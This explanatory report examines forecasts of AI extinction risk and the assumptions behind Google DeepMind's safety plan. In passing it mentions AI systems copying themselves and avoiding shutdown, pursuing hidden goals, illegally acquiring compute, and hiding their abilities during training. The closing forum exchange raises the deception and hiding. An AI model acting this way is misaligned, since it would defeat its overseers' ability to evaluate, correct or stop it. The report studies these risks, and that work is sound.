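Putting numbers on beliefs can also expose inconsistencies between them. Suppose someone gives AI extinction one chance in a million. She gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that cuts off a country's electricity, and says that if this happened, she would raise her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. These estimates are inconsistent, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is ten times her estimate for extinction by any route. If she had said only that extinction was "extremely unlikely" and that an attack would make her "much more worried", the inconsistency would have been hard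 to notice.

Forecasts also show how opinion changes as news comes in. In December 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% after a few days, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, when newspapers were still publishing confident articles both that Russia would invade and that it wouldn't. Russia invaded on 24 February.

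Forecasts of extinction by 2100 can't be checked soon, so forecasters propose to hold people accountable indirectly, by checking their predictions about AI over the next few years and trusting those who do well. This works only if people who are accurate about the next few years also tend to be accurate about the distant future.

### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions about events up to about two years ahead. They answered 172 questions, explained their answers and tried to change one another's minds. Some questions could not be settled until 2100, so the institute offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted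 what other participants would say.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Estimates also varied widely within each group. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters said 1% or more, while the lowest quarter gave figures too close to zero to see on the chart.

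Months of discussion changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians working carefully through the evidence, but less so if they look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody will ever show them to be wrong. As support, they report that the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

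The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. These dangers have little in common technically, so some of the variation in estimates probably comes from people's general sense, formed before the tournament, of how fragile civilisation is.

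There are also more ordinary explanations. Participants commenting on the announcement complained that they had waited more than a week for replies from mostly anonymous teammates and had forgotten their own reasoning by then. Who took part also matters, since about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement much concerned with extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out, versus a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not be typical of experts in general.

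A separate survey of the public suggests that people may not hold such numbers firmly. When the institute asked for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, the estimates were about a million times lower. An institute employee expected the effect of the wording to be smaller for experts, who had already thought about the question, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, but nobody had measured it for either group.

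### Why the two sides disagree

To find out what caused the disagreement, the institute brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate had little to do with even these small changes. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to politicians and the public starting to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

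The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Both groups would treat this finding as bad news. Yet a typical pair of opponents were 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would narrow that gap by only 1.2 points on average.

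Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group expected this by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery.

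Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to general views about how the world works. The groups had different priors because the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other animals after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which is a disagreement about the strength of evidence, or the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule.

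Raising someone's probability of catastrophe from 0.12% to 20% takes evidence about 200 times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. The participants evidently didn't think the arguments were nearly that strong. The study can't show how common such resistance to changing one's estimate is, because it included only 22 people, whom the institute chose because they disagreed strongly.

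### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across this and three other AI tests, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

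On each of the four tests, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, we could multiply these ratios to get about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But all four came from the same general improvement in language models, so their combined weight as evidence is probably closer to that of one or two independent results. They also support only the experts' view of how quickly AI improves, which is separate from their view of how dangerous it is.

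A tendency to expect too much of technology may have contributed to the experts' better results on AI, though it would not fully explain them. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters from both did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change.

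The institute also found no significant correlation between the accuracy of people's near-term forecasts and their estimates of long-term risk. So far, the indirect form of accountability has not shown which extinction estimates to trust. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, but those results may not help either.

### The expert panel of 2026

In June 2025 the institute started a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which appears in a table of medians. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially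 help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, but a quarter of experts gave 81% or more and a quarter gave 30% or less. OpenAI put forward its proof for one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in 2026.

The panel also shows how easily people can misread a forecast. The institute asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the "rapid" scenario for AI progress best matched reality. Its first report presented the answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress by 2030. But a panellist who was certain that 23% of her colleagues would choose that scenario, and that they would be wrong, should still have answered 23%. The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed this out, as the discussion under its post *Introducing LEAP* records.

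In May and June 2026 the institute asked the panel about catastrophe, defined as AI causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives experts' forecasts under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. If AI is still only a capable assistant by then, the median expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then, the estimates are 1%, 5% and 10%.

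These answers aren't directly comparable with the tournament's, which were about extinction. But they show that an estimate of AI risk can change fivefold depending on the capability it assumes, which isn't visible in a single figure. The severity of the event matters even more. The median expert gave a 62% probability, and the median superforecaster 70%, to an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The two groups now give similar answers on this question and on when AGI will arrive.

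Priors therefore explain much, but not all, of the disagreement about extinction. Some comes from different definitions, assumptions about progress, and opinions of theoretical argument. A single percentage doesn't show which of these is responsible.

### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests reporting more than one number. He takes his method from evidence theory, which the mathematicians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

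If we have seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, what should we say about the chance of rolling a star?

- One face in six definitely has a star. Lohn calls this 1/6 the Belief in a star, meaning the support that the evidence gives it.
- Two faces in six definitely don't have one. Subtracting the evidence against a star leaves 4/6, its Plausibility.
- One of the three faces we have seen has a star, so we might estimate the probability at 1/3, on the assumption that the hidden faces are like the visible ones.

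The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is due to our ignorance of the other faces and would disappear if we saw them. The probability of 1/3 does not show this gap, and it depends on what we assume about the hidden faces. If we give each an even chance of having a star, the probability is 5/12, or about 42%. If we use Laplace's rule, each hidden face has a 2/5 chance and the probability is about 37%. Belief and Plausibility stay at 1/6 and 4/6 under either assumption.

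For AI risk, Lohn would ask experts for three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. He calculates a probability from the first two alone:

probability = certainty for ÷ (certainty for + certainty against)

An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] gives catastrophe a probability of 25% and claims to know everything relevant. Another with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] also gives it 25%, because 0.001 is a quarter of 0.001 + 0.003, but admits to knowing almost nothing. A minister who heard only "25%" from both would think they agreed, even though the Plausibility of catastrophe is 0.25 for the first and 0.997 for the second.

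Lohn also shows that the sceptics' and the concerned group's probabilities could differ by a factor of 250 even if both groups had the same Belief in catastrophe. The triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives a probability of 0.1%, and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives 25%. The groups would then agree on how much evidence there is for catastrophe and disagree only on how much there is against it. He doubts this happened, given the arguments each group used, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle it.

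His way of getting a probability from a triplet is questionable. The expert who knows almost nothing gets 25% only by assuming that the 99.6% she doesn't know about splits between catastrophe and safety in the same ratio as the 0.4% she does. If she split it evenly, she would get about 50%.

Combining several experts' opinions is harder still. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, nothing counts against catastrophe, and the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32. If they represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the experts contradict each other in 29% of the combinations and agree on catastrophe in only 3%. Dempster's rule discards the contradictions and rescales what is left, which gives 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.04. The combined Belief therefore depends on what the experts meant by the remainder.

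Dempster's rule can also give absurd results. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, and another is 99% sure that it is concussion. Each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Because a tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, combining their opinions with the rule makes it certain. Lohn acknowledges that no combining rule is always right, and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable". He advises officials to keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against it.

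### Ranges instead of single numbers

Philosophers have a related proposal, called imprecise credence, in which a person's opinion is represented by the range of probabilities she considers reasonable. Someone with little evidence about human extinction from AI then need not choose between 0.1% and 25%. Defenders say this distinguishes a coin we know to be fair from a coin we know nothing about, even though we might give heads 50% in both cases.

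Each probability in the range changes by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. Suppose we find evidence that is five times as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't. The bottom of the range rises from 0.1% to 0.5% and the top from 25% to about 63%, so both ends move in the right direction but end up further apart in percentage points. If the range had included everything between 0 and 100%, the evidence would not have changed it, because each probability in it could still be reached by updating from a lower one. A person who is too cautious to exclude any probabilities at the start therefore cannot learn from the evidence.

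In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga objected that imprecise credences can lead people to turn down free money. Suppose someone's credence in a claim ranges from 10% to 80%. We offer her a bet that loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and then a second bet with the winnings and losses reversed. The first looks bad if the probability is 80%, and the second looks bad if it is 10%, so she may decline both. Together they would have earned her $5 for certain. She could avoid this by considering the two bets together, but people often have to make real decisions one at a time, without knowing what they will be offered next.

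### Probabilities that depend on the language

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) gives a more technical reason for preferring ranges. The post calls a probability canonical if every reasonable scientific framework would give roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical because observations of orbits lead to similar estimates. According to the post, the chance of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, even for a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power.

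The argument uses the kind of prior that AIXI has, which favours shorter programs and so depends on the programming language. One language might make it easy to describe machines with dangerous hidden goals, while another might make it easy to describe institutions adapting to new technology. Suppose, for illustration, that the programs for catastrophe are ten bits shorter than those for safety in the first language and ten bits longer in the second. The odds then start at about 1,000 to 1 in favour of catastrophe in the first language and 1,000 to 1 against it in the second. Someone using the second language would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a million to reach the odds at which a user of the first began.

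According to the post, we aren't getting such evidence, because both sorts of hypothesis predict the history observed so far, in which no catastrophe has happened. Some events even increase the disagreement. If a new model finds many security flaws in software, one person may conclude that capabilities are advancing faster than our ability to control them, while another may see a warning that will prompt governments to act in time.

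This doesn't make every number equally reasonable, because the length of the program that translates one language into another limits how far the probabilities based on them can differ. But the post doesn't calculate that length for any real pair of views, and nobody has written down a worldview as a programming language, so we can't tell how wide the resulting range would be.

The claim about evidence also seems too strong. A theory on which AI systems tend to develop dangerous hidden goals should predict more deception in tests of existing models than a theory on which they don't, so test results can favour one over the other long before any catastrophe. The post's own remedy relies on this. Opponents would agree in advance on an observable event that would have to precede a catastrophe, and on which way it should move their estimates. One of the post's examples is an AI illegally acquiring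 $100 million worth of computing power. Rosenberg and colleagues had already tried something similar with their cruxes, and their best question would have closed only a twentieth of the gap.

The argument also concerns definitions. People sometimes define existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and no finite period of observation can confirm that a loss is permanent, though this isn't a problem for questions about extinction by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues counted a collapse as unrecoverable if it lasted a million years, which makes the question precise but hardly easier to check.

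### When the argument itself may be wrong

Sometimes the difficulty is a probability that looks too precise because it comes from a detailed argument. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg considered such cases in 2010, after physicists had calculated that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, had a negligible chance of destroying the Earth. They pointed out that a calculation of this kind gives the risk only if the calculation is sound. The full probability is:

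P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument gives a risk of one in a billion, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, in which case we would put the risk at 1%. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility of a mistake contributes 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000. The total is therefore about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

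Such mistakes do happen. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion.

The formula still needs a prior, which in the example is the 1% we would believe without the argument. If we had said one in a million instead, the total would have been only two in a billion, so the formula matters less for fears that seem far-fetched to begin with. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Bostrom on the need to allow for this kind of error, and reply that no model can estimate the chance that it is itself wrong, so anyone who follows his advice will have to guess. They are right, but we can base the guess on how often similar calculations have turned out to contain mistakes.

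Nobody has an argument that the risk from AGI is one in a billion, so the correction matters at less extreme figures. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that the risk is 0.01%, is 90% sure the argument is sound, and would estimate 5% if it were not. Her probability should be about 0.5%, fifty times the argument's figure. The same arithmetic applies to arguments for a high risk. Someone who has an argument for a 90% risk, thinks there is a 40% chance that it is flawed, and would estimate 2% if it were should end up at about 55%.

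## How capable to assume AGI will be

The expert panel's estimates of catastrophic risk depended heavily on how capable AI would be by 2030. Anyone who wants to estimate the risk or prepare for it therefore needs an assumption about capability. In April 2025 Shah and colleagues published the five assumptions behind Google DeepMind's safety plan, with their evidence for each:

- Developers will go on building the most advanced AI within the current paradigm for the foreseeable future.
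- AI will not stop improving at a task once it equals the most capable human.
- Nobody knows when highly capable AI will arrive, and a date before the end of the decade is plausible.
- AI that automates research could plausibly set off accelerating progress.
- General AI ability will not make large jumps if computing power, data and research effort rise steadily.

The claims about dates and acceleration say only that something is plausible, so they need much less evidence than a forecast would.

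### The current paradigm

Shah and colleagues define the paradigm very broadly. In it, developers use more and more computing power and data, rely on learning and search to turn these into ability, and look for algorithms that use them efficiently. Albanie, a co-author, says in Filan's interview *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* that the assumption would still hold if developers stopped using transformers. It would fail if AGI came from simulated copies of human brains, or from programs that hardly learn. Filan points out that a narrower assumption would be harder to believe but would justify more specific research.

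The main evidence is the track record of the present approach. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, faster than mobile phones (twofold) or genome sequencing (3.3-fold) spread at their peak. Better algorithms also cut the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program, by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Shah and colleagues also cite a study by Epoch AI, which found that supplies of electricity, chips and data would probably allow a training run in 2030 that is 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. They add that investment and trained staff favour the present approach, but success attracts both, so this is hardly separate evidence.

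Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough check. If the paradigm began with AlexNet in 2012 and has lasted the 14 years since, its chance of lasting four more, to the end of 2030, is 15/19, or about 79%.

Sarma and colleagues describe the case against expecting current AI methods to lead to AGI. Yann LeCun argues that language models, which produce text one piece at a time, can't reach human-level intelligence because they have no model of the world, no sensory contact with it and no ability to plan. He proposes systems that learn abstract representations of the world by observing it. Gary Marcus, a psychologist, is more pessimistic and doubts how far any kind of deep learning can go. Critics who share his doubts say deep learning needs too much data, fails in unfamiliar situations and handles cause and effect poorly.

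Even if LeCun is right about language models, DeepMind's assumption could still hold, because his alternative is also a neural network that learns from large amounts of data and would count as part of the current paradigm. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with the symbolic reasoning of older AI, which would contradict the assumption only if learning became a minor part of the system.

Progress since 2024 counts against the idea that language models were close to their limit. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since that release, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training.

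The critics have evidence too. Developers had to add something to plain text prediction, and the gains may be narrower than they look. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It found no acceleration on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't been training models for this setup. If so, the skills they did train for have not carried over well, which is what Marcus would expect. However, there were few early WeirdML results, so the test could have missed an acceleration.

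The assumption would be false if progress within the paradigm nearly stopped before AI became dangerous, or if a different paradigm replaced it. In the first case, much of DeepMind's safety research would be wasted, but there would be less danger to protect against. In the second, the plan might be useless against the new systems, which would still be improving.

### The human ceiling

AI would have a human ceiling if it stopped improving once it equalled the best people. There is no such ceiling in chess, where a computer beat the world champion in 1997. By 2024 the best program had a rating of 3643, while the highest any human has reached is 2882. By the usual rating formula, the program would score about 98.8% of the points against that player, though the ratings come from separate pools and are only roughly comparable. Another example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional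 shape from its amino acid sequence more accurately than any scientist can.

Chess programs and AlphaFold show that human ability isn't a universal ceiling for AI, but they don't show that the abilities that would make a system an AGI have no such ceiling. Both systems had a source of correct answers that didn't depend on human opinion. A chess program can play itself millions of times, and the rules determine who won. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had already measured. For questions such as whether a policy is wise, where the only standard is what people think of the answer, training might bring a system up to human level but no further, because it would have no better standard to learn from.

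Shah and colleagues also argue that AI is becoming more general, so superhuman ability should spread to more tasks. Their remaining claim is that nothing in principle would stop AI at human level. They looked for arguments that it would stop there and didn't find any, but they admit that this evidence is "somewhat anecdotal".

Failing to find a good argument for a ceiling on AGI's capabilities is evidence against a ceiling, but how strong depends on how likely the search was to find one if a ceiling existed. Suppose we initially gave a ceiling a 20% chance, and the search had a 50% chance of finding a good argument for it if it existed. The failed search changes the odds of a ceiling from 20:80 to 10:80, which lowers its probability to about 11%. If the search was done by people at a company trying to build AGI, and had only a 10% chance of finding such an argument, the probability falls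 only to about 18%.

The mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026 are better evidence about AGI than chess programs are. They are closer to general ability, because language models can also write software and answer medical questions. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) lists such results, including two proofs that human mathematicians had not managed. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows that the equations' solutions for a fluid under an outside force can break down in a finite time. The other is a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones.

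However, the two proofs came in a field where a computer can check the work, so they don't answer the worry about tasks that depend on judgment. There is also some doubt about how original AI mathematics is. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI had solved three of the 50 unsolved problems in one of its benchmarks, and that even AI's most impressive contributions to mathematics had so far applied known techniques. The two proofs show at least that AI could prove results that people had not already proved.

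To falsify the assumption, we would need to see AI level off near the best human performance in many fields while computing power and research effort kept growing. Many existing tests couldn't distinguish such a plateau from continued progress. When people write the answer key, a system can't score above 100%, so it gets no credit for knowing more than they do. Unsolved problems and forecasts of real events are better tests because they can measure performance above the human level.

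A ceiling on AI capability would also matter less than it seems to. A thousand copies of an expert, each working ten times as fast, could do in one day what would take the expert about 27 years, if the work could be divided among them. People couldn't read everything the copies produced, so they would still need AI to help supervise them. The copies would also get cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed amount of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. If it fell fourfold each year, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $240,000 in six years, even if AI never became more capable.

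### Uncertain dates

Shah and colleagues support their assumption about dates by noting that forecasts vary widely and forecasters have often been wrong. In 1970 the statistician I. J. Good expected a machine with human intelligence in about 1993. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then revised the date to 2040 in 1999. A review of 95 predictions found that expert predictions looked no different from amateur ones, and that many put AI 15 to 25 years away.

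This record is a good reason to be uncertain, but it doesn't favour 2030 over 2130. If forecasters are so unreliable, it means little that some of them give early dates. Shah and colleagues single out one forecast as the best example of support for early dates. It gave an 80% chance that by 2029 a program would pass a version of Turing's test with two-hour interviews. That is a different milestone, because a program could seem human for two hours and still be a mediocre engineer.

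No arrival date for AGI could show that people were wrong to be uncertain about the timing. Saying that AGI could plausibly arrive before the end of the decade is more informative, and it would look wrong if progress stalled well before then.

So far the evidence has moved in its favour. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast on Metaculus, which uses a fairly low bar for AGI, moved from about 2070 to about 2033 between 2020 and early 2026. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Companies have reasons to announce ambitious targets, but by its own measurements OpenAI met the earlier one on time.

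### When progress would accelerate

In 1965 Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. It might not, because later improvements could be harder to find. Shah and colleagues use a model from the economist Charles Jones to weigh the two effects:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software (how much a given computer can do with it), I is research effort, and θ is a constant. λ determines how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress, and λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. β determines how much harder the software gets to improve as it gets better.

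Now suppose that AI does all the research, using a fixed stock of computers, c. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, so I = c × A. Substituting this gives:

growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, growth gets faster as the software improves. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. Progress therefore accelerates when:

r = λ/β > 1

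For example, if λ − β is 0.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 13% less time than the one before. If the first took a year, efficiency would become infinite in less than eight years. Infinite efficiency is impossible, and Genewein and colleagues note that such growth normally levels off long before that point. Nobody knows where it would level off for AI. If λ − β is −0.2, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before.

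Nobody has measured r for the most advanced AI, so researchers use other software as a guide. The best data come from computer chess, for which *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) estimates r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. A value below 1 suggests that progress would slow down, but this estimate is only a little more than one standard error below 1. The paper gives 90% intervals for four other kinds of software, and the chess interval in the table is calculated from the standard error.

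| Software | 90% interval for r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.58 to 1.08 |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Linear programming | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| SAT solvers | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Shah and colleagues say that the estimates outside chess are above 1 but not significantly so. However, the interval for SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, is entirely above 1. Even the chess estimate is uncertain, because better programs may have attracted more programmers, and the data can't separate that effect from the effect of effort on progress.

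### Experiments, people and duplicated work

The model leaves out experiments, which use a lot of computing power. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 100 large experiments a month. With ten times as many AI researchers, it could choose the experiments more carefully, but it still couldn't run 1,000 of them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to estimate how well research labour can replace computing power. In its main model the two are good substitutes, so progress could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. In a second model, which accounts for the most advanced experiments getting larger, adding only one of them helps little. Shah and colleagues accept that leaving out experiments makes their model too optimistic, but note that assuming a fixed stock of chips makes it too cautious, since companies keep buying more.

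Trammell (2026) makes a different objection in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A factory that doubles its workers and machines can make twice as many chairs, but two research teams that discover the same thing have produced only one discovery. The model keeps λ constant however many researchers there are. If λ falls once there are billions of them, progress could accelerate at first and then stop accelerating.

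Even with r below 1, progress could surge at the start. The research organisation Forethought argues that soon after AI can do AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress ten times as fast at first, though the speedup would fade.

The work that people still do also limits acceleration. If they had to do a tenth of it themselves, with no overlap between their part and the rest, even infinitely fast AI could make the whole process only ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates progress that makes AI cheaper to run from progress that reduces the share of tasks only people can do. Cheaper AI lets a laboratory run more AI researchers of the kind it already has, but each addition helps less if they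 all have to wait for the same few people.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how close developers are to acceleration that would continue without extra people or chips. They calculate that this would require each additional point on Epoch AI's index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. The figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, judging by how much engineers say AI speeds them up, and it has recently been rising. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a rough calculation and warn that AI could get much better at AI research without improving as quickly at other work.

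### Research automation at OpenAI

OpenAI's figures show rapid automation of some tasks. According to OpenAI, its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. In a breakdown by type of work, they succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Some of the improvement since March may have come from researchers changing which tasks they delegated. The agents may also have had some human help with tasks counted as completed on their own, since in an earlier set of figures, for the first half of the year, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

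*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that people came up with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some researchers who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with important insights. Another thought he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

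The same article reports that the agents' working time rose from half an eight-hour day per researcher to 5.7 such days. OpenAI's best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the capabilities index, while Epoch AI estimates that the field has improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. If agents were already driving a strong feedback loop, we might expect a bigger difference between these rates. But much of the increase in agents' work is recent, and its effects may appear only in later models.

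None of this refutes the claim that acceleration is plausible. A laboratory could refute it by automating nearly all its research and still improving its models no faster unless it bought more chips. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, takes the possibility of acceleration seriously. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory.

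### Jumps in ability

Shah and colleagues allow for very fast progress but not for large jumps relative to inputs. Suppose that ability rises by one step each time research effort doubles, and that human researchers take two years to double their effort. If AI takes over the research and doubles the effort every week, ability rises by one step a week instead of one step every two years, but each doubling still adds only one step.

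AI Impacts looked for historical jumps on measures that people were trying to improve. It found several that each equaled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. The first atomic bombs, for example, released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as TNT. Since it had to search widely to find these cases, AI Impacts concluded that such a jump in AI was fairly unlikely. The usual explanation for their rarity is that big research efforts divide into many smaller problems, so suddenly solving one doesn't help much if the others still limit progress.

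The atomic bomb is an awkward example, because it used a new source of energy instead of improving on chemical explosives. A change that large in AI would be a new paradigm, and Shah and colleagues say they would then have to rethink their plan anyway. The case for continuity therefore depends partly on the assumption that the current paradigm will last.

Tests of AI systems also suggest that general ability rises fairly smoothly. Researchers have predicted average scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts tests of different difficulty on a common scale, using no information about dates or computing power, and finds that ability has risen at a constant rate.

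Scores on individual tasks can jump, though sometimes the scoring method exaggerates the change. Suppose a model has to get all ten digits of a number right to earn a mark. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of getting them all right rises from about 11% to 60%. Measuring accuracy digit by digit would show a smaller change. But the jump matters to a customer who needs the whole number, and Shah and colleagues concede that people often identify the smoother measure only afterwards.

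Approaches that assume continuity can tolerate some jumps, as long as these are rare, affect only narrow abilities and don't take a model from being unable to do something to doing it reliably. Reasoning models are hard to judge by these conditions. Epoch AI found that, on most of its measures, they brought a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep. This affected more than one narrow skill, though models did not suddenly go from failing at tasks to doing them reliably. It also isn't clear whether scores rose more than the increase in inputs would predict. Epoch AI plotted scores against dates, and around the same time developers were using much more computing power for reinforcement learning and for letting models think for longer. A proper test would compare the scores with what researchers had predicted from all these inputs. A result far outside the predicted range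 on many tasks at once would count against continuity.

### Finding mistakes in time

If small increases in inputs produce only small increases in ability, developers can test each system before building a slightly more capable one. This would give them a chance to discover that they were wrong about the paradigm, the ceiling or the speed of progress while the mistake was still small. But if a single training run could go from today's models to something far beyond any human, the first evidence of a mistake might be a system that nobody had prepared for. Wrongly assuming continuity can therefore keep developers from noticing errors in all their other assumptions.

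The forum post *Continuity Assumptions* argues that if AI capabilities grow continuously, there should be systems that try to deceive people but are bad at it, and researchers can learn from them. One reader replied that continuity would be little help if AI went from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence in 24 hours, because nobody would have time to study the systems in between. The post's author answered that developers could stop the training run at around human level. Another reader asked how developers would know when the system had reached that level if it had a reason to hide its ability.

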